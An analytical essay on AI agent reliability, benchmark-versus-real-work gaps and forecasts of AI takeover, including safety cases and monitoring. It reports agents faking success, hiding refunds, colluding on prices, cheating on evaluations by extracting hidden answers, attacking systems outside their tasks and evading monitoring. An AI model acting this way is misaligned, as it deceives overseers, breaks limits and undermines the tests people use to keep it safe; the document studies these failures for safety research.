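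If the curve of success rate against task length is equally steep for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR found that a single steepness for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate one for each model. With that assumption and the correction for timing errors, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes, about five times its 80% horizon of an hour and a half. If horizons double every 131 days, a fivefold increase takes about ten months, so agents would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reach 50%.

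The delay for 99% reliability would be much longer: almost three years under METR's curve, or a little over two assuming a constant failure rate. These figures are shaky for the reasons METR gives for not reporting a 99% horizon, but they suggest why agents that can do impressive work remain unsuitable for jobs where one failure in a hundred is too many.

A fixed delay in months also produces a growing gap in hours. When the 50% horizon is 10 hours, an agent with this curve has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. When the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 8, so the gap has grown from about 8 hours to 32. Whether reliability is falling behind therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in hours or in months.

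It isn't clear that the steepness is fixed. In the uncorrected figures, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, compared with about five and a half times for GPT-5, which would mean that the 80% horizon was growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. But counting the very short tasks as passes for Opus 4.6 lowers its ratio to about four and a half, so a few careless failures on easy tasks may explain the difference.

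One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that by Claude 4.5, the rate at which agents become less reliable as tasks get longer had basically caught up with the rate for the people METR timed. The participant calls this trend quite noisy and prefers to extrapolate the time horizon directly.

Some of the lag in Princeton's results comes from how the team measures consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent therefore scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. As an agent gets better at a task it used to fail every time, its consistency drops from 1 to 0 by the time it succeeds in half its runs, then climbs to only 0.36 when it succeeds in 80% of them.

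The tracker's scores fit this pattern of consistency improving later than ability. The weakest agent, with an accuracy of 16.7%, scored 0.80 for consistency. The five agents with accuracies between 44% and 53% scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and the four most accurate, at 75% to 80%, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. These scores compare models from different companies rather than follow one model as it improves, but they make the slow average improvement less worrying than it first appears.

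The overall reliability scores aren't easy to compare with accuracy either. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because most agents already score close to the maximum for coping with disruptions. Overall reliability therefore has less room to rise than accuracy and can't improve as fast.

AISI's Zero Energy range offers a more direct comparison, because it involves long runs by recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved it, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it on every attempt. Going from never to always took about five months, which is faster than we would expect if reliability always lagged far behind ability. But the range is only one network, and an agent that solves it every time may still be unreliable on others.

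The evidence that reliability will keep lagging is stronger for open-ended work. Princeton found moderate gains in reliability on structured customer-service tasks and barely any on GAIA's open-ended questions. Models have improved somewhat on METR's judgment tasks. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI, a task on which every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR has only a few tasks like this, and its researcher Matt Putz calls them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Nobody can yet draw a trend line for work in which an agent has to notice for itself that it has gone wrong.

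## How agents perform in real work compared with benchmarks

AI agents do worse at real jobs than on benchmarks. We should expect this, because agents have the most trouble recovering when mistakes are hard to notice, as they are in a lot of paid work. The gap is much wider in some kinds of work than in others, and in several it shrank quickly during 2026.

### Why benchmark tasks are easier

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program can score the results. This makes it easier to compare agents fairly, but the tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

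Suppose someone tests the building firm's agent by giving it an invoice and the order book and asking whether to pay. In the real office, the price on the invoice might include a surcharge the owner agreed to over the phone and never wrote down. The agent would have to notice the figures don't match, suspect an innocent explanation, and ask the right person.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks of professional work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In all three, the agent receives one written request, works alone and hands in a result. Human workers usually go back and forth with a client, who may not know what they want until they see a first attempt. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the relevant files, while APEX-Agents mixes them with duplicates and half-finished projects. None of the three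 gives the agent a company's general policies or strategy to take into account.

Brand and Burnham conclude that an agent with a high score would be a useful assistant but would not replace a whole employee. People would hand over more tasks and spend more of their own time planning and checking.

Benchmark scores also tend not to count side effects. On AISI's first cyber range, agents lost no points for setting off alarms. If the building firm's agent paid an invoice correctly but deleted last year's records in the process, it would still get full marks on a test that checked only the payment. The next attempt would start with a fresh copy of the records, which a real firm might not have.

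The subjects that benchmarks cover also make agents look more capable than they are. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human jobs and skills, and found that the benchmarks mostly test work outside the areas where most labour and economic value lie. An agent's average score across popular benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how it would do in an average job.

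However, a benchmark can be harder than the job in one respect, because the agent can't ask anyone for help. A new employee who had to finish every project without asking questions would also do badly.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming provides the best evidence on this gap, because researchers can score the same work both with automated tests and by hand. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, wrote code that passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to use.

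All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took for a whole task. So the agent had done a good part of the work, but the projects couldn't have used it until a programmer fixed it.

In March, METR (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and better judges. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real problems that open-source projects have fixed. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to accept.

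The adjustment is important because maintainers also reject some human work. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and they approved only about 68%. The AI's acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below its benchmark score without the adjustment, and 24 points below with it.

Many of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the result as a lasting limit on what agents can do. The result is better evidence of what happens when people use an agent's first attempt without checking it.

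The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so later models may have closed some of the gap.

Companies have come to rely on AI-written code. The Decoder's "Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI" reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, and that human developers review the code. But Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't distinguish between typing one sentence of guidance and spending a day on corrections, but it implies that roughly one change in eight needed no human steering or contribution.

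### Whether AI makes programmers faster

An agent's code can save time even when it needs fixing before anyone would accept it. METR estimated in 2025 that the 15 agent attempts it reviewed would take 42 minutes each to fix, while the tasks had taken people an average of 78 minutes to do from scratch. Using the agent would therefore save a programmer time if giving it instructions and checking its work took less than 36 minutes.

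In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). People still cite this result, but the AI tools in the trial have since been replaced several times.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. But after talking to participants, METR thinks AI was probably helping more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It also thinks the trial probably understated the benefit, because of which developers and tasks were missing from it.

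Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study.

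More recently, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Research involves more than coding, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster while nothing else changed, the researcher would get about 1.8 times as much done, or 2.4 times as much if coding took up two-thirds.

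Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. This conclusion assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which METR's reviews of AI code give some reason to doubt. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

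Epoch AI looked at the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The models could all have overestimated in the same way. Even so, these figures would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI still slows programmers down.

### Freelance projects and professional work

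Few jobs outside programming have anything like software tests, so measuring AI's performance in them usually means paying people to review its work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* does this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. The projects took an average of about 29 hours of human work, although half took less than 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

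When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Both later scores date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

Part of the gain came from better working conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours for each project and more professional software. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back until it was good enough or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. A business would need a similar setup to get the same results.

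The Center also tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human one, then tested it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a benchmark with an AI judge may be useful for comparing agents but not for measuring how much work they can do.

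On METR's software tasks, agents fail more often as the time a person would need increases, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks got longer. Current agents can't properly transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on code therefore poorly predicts which freelance jobs an agent can do.

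*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of professions and uses scripts instead of human reviewers. Its nearly 1,500 tasks span 55 fields and come mostly from projects that experts had completed in their own work. In June the highest-scoring agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks. It completed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but completed only 23.3% of the exam's tasks that suit command-line agents.

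By autumn, Snorkel AI, which helps fund the exam, listed Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on the earlier set of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports November results on a revised set of 122 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9%, followed by the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The November scores aren't directly comparable with June's because the tasks have changed.

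OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a maths benchmark, and 100% on a hacking benchmark, yet the same model fails more than half of the exam's ordinary professional tasks. Many failures on the exam are near misses. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit while fully completing only 45.9% of the tasks. A near miss is very useful if a person can easily spot what is missing, but it may do more harm than an obvious failure if nobody checks.

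### Running a shop

All of these projects end when the agent hands in its work. An agent running a business also has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions and with customers who respond to what it does. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

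Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees kept talking it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all of its customers were employees, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, but it started offering them again within days.

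In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking costs and customers. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to simple procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, acting as its boss, helped less because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

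The agents' bookkeeping had improved much more than their judgement about whom to believe, and Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom that winter, reporters used forged documents to convince the agents that a board had suspended the boss, and Claudius gave its stock away.

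Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. One agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI. An agent might also misread a delivery date, decide that the business had failed and never recover.

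A year later, in a revised version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the $500 into about $8,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money. It told a customer that a refund was on the way but never sent it, and it agreed on prices with rival sellers. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers but no colleagues who try to get a free PlayStation for fun, so an agent can do very well in it and still lose money in an office. All the office trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to trick.

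### Robots and laboratory work

Claudius needed people to fill its fridge. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI, tested whether language models could do physical work themselves by giving several of them control of a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. The company reported in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026) that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 out of 100 attempts.

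This success rate of about 60% is impressive for a general-purpose model, but an employer would not keep a worker who failed at two jobs in five. With only 100 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The simulation also leaves out worn parts, wet floors and damage from falls. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes robots as still struggling in unstructured environments, except for self-driving cars, which are now in mass use and have promising early safety records.

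An AI can also act by guiding a person. In "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology tasks with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

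Language models do very well on written biology tests, so this result is a good example of the gap between knowing biology and doing laboratory work. But the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, and people who already had laboratory skills might have benefited more from them.

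### How the agents fail

Missing context causes many of the failures. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures on their exam came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a makeshift script instead of using the software an expert would choose. Snorkel AI's other benchmarks had similar results. The best model made only 30.5% of insurance decisions correctly when the evidence was incomplete and scattered, and 27.8% of manufacturing decisions when it came from several departments and suppliers. Giving agents better company records would prevent some of these failures, but records can't include information that nobody passed on, such as a phone call the owner forgot to mention.

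Poor judgement of people is harder to measure because most benchmarks don't involve other people. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes projects that require direct contact with the client. The best evidence comes from the shop trials, where Claudius believed a forged document, even though AI models in the persuasion experiments could out-argue champion debaters in a short chat. Persuading a stranger depends largely on producing good arguments quickly, whereas a shopkeeper has to consider customers' motives.

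Agents can also drift away from what they were doing. Claudius forgot its own policy on discounts, and at one point promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In early tests on the Remote Labor Index, agents changed a house's design from one view to the next. Inconsistencies of this kind appeared in 14.8% of the failed projects, less often than poor quality (45.6%) or incomplete work (35.7%). Drift probably matters more in a job that never ends, but newer models may be less prone to it. The clearest examples are from 2025, and Opus 4.6 kept its simulated business going for a year.

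False reports of success may be the most troublesome failure, because they make every other kind harder to find. One client on the Remote Labor Index wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are generally too optimistic about their own work, which is why adding a critic helped. Its newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.5, so better models don't necessarily report their work more honestly.

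### How quickly the gap is closing

The gap between benchmark and real-world performance is narrowest in hacking, where agents broke into real companies within months of completing simulated attacks. It is also fairly narrow for software whose behaviour is easy to test, provided that someone reviews the code. It is wider for professional projects, and probably widest where an agent has to handle physical objects or deal with people who might mislead it.

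Scores on professional work have risen quickly. The last row of the table draws on Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam, original tasks | 24.0% (June 2026) | 38.2% (autumn 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (February 2026) | 43.5% (later in 2026) |

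The Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but five out of six projects still needed a human. The increase matters more for forecasting the next few years, but an employer deciding whether to dismiss a designer today has more reason to look at the projects that still needed a human.

Work that people would accept may be improving more slowly than work that passes tests. In METR's study of code changes, the rate at which maintainers accepted the changes rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best available at their release. If the difference is real, the gap between the two measures was still growing in 2025, even though agents were improving on both.

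All of these are still tests, even if the tasks come from real jobs. Google DeepMind's figure for code changes that need human help measures actual work. Publishing it every few months would show more directly whether agents are learning to work without human help.

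## What the gap means for forecasts of takeover

No test measures the chance of an AI takeover, so forecasters have to combine evidence of what AI systems can do with judgements about what they will try to do and how people will respond. The gap between test scores and dependable work greatly affects some of these forecasts and barely affects others.

### Multiplying a chain of premises

Carlsmith breaks the question into six premises about the period up to 2070. The first is that people will be able to build and afford AI agents that make plans, understand what gaining power over humans would involve, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. The second is that there will be strong incentives to use these agents. The third is that agents that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to use.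 The fourth is that some of the agents in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. The result was about 5% in April 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. The result can be low even when every premise is more likely than not. If all six premises had a probability of 60%, it would be just under 5%.

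Unreliability affects several of these premises. An agent that loses track of a long plan is not yet the kind of planner Carlsmith has in mind, and companies have less reason to use it. Unreliability most affects the premise that power-seeking will grow until humans can't reverse it, because people may notice an agent's failures and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. Correction might be as easy as shutting down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, or as hard as removing one that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thinks it might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but doesn't count on it.

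He also points out that a system's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time. Forecasters therefore can't treat an agent's success rate on an unguarded cyber range as the probability that it would beat a real security team.

The gap matters more for near-term forecasts than for distant ones. METR's curves suggest that agents become reliable at tasks months or a few years after they can first do them. That delay could make a six-month forecast like Cotra's wrong, but it would hardly change a forecast for 2070, like Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's estimate would fall much only if agents stayed unreliable for decades or people used the delay to make AI safer.

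Early failures are useful warnings, but Carlsmith gives three reasons to doubt that developers would make good use of them. First, developers might fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, punishing a system for lying might only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting when they would be caught, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem remains unsolved. Third, some developers may carry on despite the warnings because they think the risk is small or the rewards are worth it.

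### Forecasts built on time horizons

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI learns to do nearly all of a company's coding, then speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI takes over. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later.

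The AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, has since built the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this milestone would be reached. Its inputs were the current horizon, its rate of growth and a guess about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

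Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds just over a year to a simple projection of when an Automated Coder would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses in April were that horizons were doubling every four months and that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year. If a year means 2,000 working hours, Claude Opus 4.6, with an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, was nearly 11 doublings short. Those doublings would take until about September 2029. Starting from its 50% horizon of 12 hours, the same growth would reach 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028.

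Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year before the date this calculation gives for 80% reliability. The full model allows each doubling to take less time than the last, which could explain the difference. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that the setting for this speed-up could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecast depends far more on the assumed shape of future growth than on the present gap in reliability.

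The required horizon is also a guess. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) forecast that AI research would start speeding up substantially at around 80% reliability on month-long tasks. That was four years away if horizons doubled every 170 days, and less than three if they doubled every four months. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one after seeing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. This may have been sensible, but his impression of one model then affected both the starting point of the forecast and the horizon it had to reach.

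The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered an update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

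By August the forecasters were less happy with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the method as having "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters added two other measures: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

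The AI Futures Project prefers to base forecasts on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would be equivalent to engineers working 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would take about 21 months and put the Automated Coder in May 2028. But if engineers were only 4% faster in August, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same doubling rate would put it in spring 2030.

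Uplift has an important advantage over a time horizon because it accounts for the hours engineers spend correcting an agent's mistakes. However, much of the evidence for it comes from employees' estimates of their own speed, which may be too high. Brendan Halstead suggests that models' judgement and alignment could improve more slowly than their technical skill. If so, uplift might grow more slowly once those weaknesses became the main limit on engineers' work.

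### The November revision

The biggest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

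All of the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

The forecasters were right to change their minds after such a large surprise, but the surprise should also reduce confidence in the model. In August, forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons had all given similar dates. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign, though methods that agree can still share the same mistake. The forecasters have several ideas about why the model was wrong, but no firm explanation.

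METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. If research depends increasingly on choosing good questions and recognising bad results, AI might keep speeding up the easy parts while people still limit the pace of the rest.

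We couldn't predict a takeover from a forecast of AI research alone, even a perfect one. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, progress could be slower than expected even after AI automates AI research, because some work can't happen in parallel. If one experiment depends on the result of another, even a million researchers have to wait for that result. A takeover would also require AI systems that seek power, can hide this from their developers, and can overcome everyone who tries to stop them.

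The AI Futures Project checks its AI 2027 story against events, but this mostly tests the part about technical progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable trends was about 65% as fast as in the story, and they later raised this estimate to 75%. That is an impressive record for such specific predictions, but it is little evidence for the chapters in which AI systems deceive their developers and people keep trusting them, since those events would come later.

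### The inability argument

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough now. The developer can justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the technique in 1965.

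The simplest kind of safety case for AI is an inability argument, which holds that a system isn't capable of causing the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses one in its sketch of a safety case for a current system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to make this argument about hacking.

The developer starts by listing ways the model could help someone do unacceptable damage. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded person with no hacking expertise who wants to find flaws in a power company's software. The developer must test at least the easiest of these, because a model that can't help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one.

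Since nobody can test the model on a real power company, the developer chooses practice tasks to stand in for the attack. The developer then needs evidence that people who fail the tasks would also fail at the attack, and a pass mark based on how well people of different skill levels do on the tasks. If a beginner using the model still scores below a trained apprentice, the model passes the safety test.

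Finally, the developer has to show that its tests measured the model's best performance. Evaluators should try many prompts, give the model suitable tools and, for the most serious threats, train it further on examples. They should also rule out sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag.

The argument can fail at any of these steps, and Goemans and colleagues list ways it might. A company in a hurry to release a product could choose tasks that the model does badly on. A government could train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the evaluators did. Some attacks may be so new that nobody thought to test for them, so the developer would have to watch for them after release and be willing to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that companies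 have strong incentives not to do that.

This kind of argument gets weaker as models approach the top of the tests, because it uses a model's failures to set an upper limit on what the model can do. Researchers can roughly locate the limit of a model that fails half of the hard tasks, but once it passes all of them, they know only that its limit is somewhere higher.

The developer can then look for harder tests, but these take time to build, and models may soon pass them too, as happened with AISI's Zero Energy range. Or it can argue that passing the test doesn't make a model dangerous. This may be true, but if the developer would have used a low score as evidence of safety, it needs a good reason to dismiss a high one.

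One could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model would choose not to. Both claims are harder to support, because safeguards have to work against people or agents trying to get around them, and a claim about what a model would choose requires evidence about its motives.

The 2024 template was also about people using AI. Goemans and colleagues considered attacks by AI acting on its own speculative and left them for later work. Agents have now broken into real companies without being told to, so an argument that AI is unable to take over has to depend on some other weakness, such as difficulty staying hidden or surviving a determined effort to remove it. METR's verdicts of low risk depend largely on these weaknesses, but there are far fewer tests for them than for hacking.

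### Which way the tests err

Agents look weaker than they are when evaluators give them small token budgets or poor instructions, leave out tools, or test them alone when a group could share discoveries. They look stronger than they are when the tasks are clean, there are no defenders, or they can find the answers online.

These errors don't cancel out, because they affect estimates of different abilities. A test that gives an agent a small budget on an unguarded network might underestimate the agent's ability to find a way in and overestimate how long it would last once a security team started looking.

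For some conclusions, whether a test is easier or harder than a real attack matters more than how large the difference is. An agent that fails on an unguarded network despite a large budget and good tools would probably fail on a guarded one too, so its failure is good evidence of safety. If it succeeds, we learn much less about how it would do on a guarded network. On a harder test, with real defences and a tight budget, success is strong evidence of ability, but failure might only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

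A test meant to show that a model is safe should be as easy for the model as possible, while a test meant to show that it is dangerous should be as hard as a real attack. A single test result therefore often can't support both arguments. Most public tests fall between these two levels of difficulty.

### When models cheat

Cheating makes it hard to tell whether a score overstates or understates a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how the institute used an AI monitor to look for models that broke the rules of its hacking tests. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, unprompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the exercise, or probed the scoring software for the answer.

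In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have worked if those systems had been less secure.

More capable models didn't cheat more often, so how developers train a model probably affects cheating more than its ability does. Asking models about their behaviour was a poor way to catch cheating, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated its published results. Its scores are therefore more trustworthy than those of an unchecked benchmark, although the reviewers could have missed the best-hidden cheating.

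METR (2026) had a more serious problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

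The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A forecaster could reach very different dates from the same test just by choosing a different figure.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring programming skill. But in a forecast of takeover, this rule may leave out the most relevant part of the result. One of the model's tricks was to extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An agent that can do this has shown a skill that could be very useful for escaping human control, even though it hasn't done the task.

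METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. The judgement was reasonable, but a trend is a weak basis for an inability argument because it can't rule out the sudden jump that people worry about.

METR was also reassured that the model's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents during its own use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. About two weeks later, copies of the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in internal use, not in tests, but it still seems too optimistic in hindsight.

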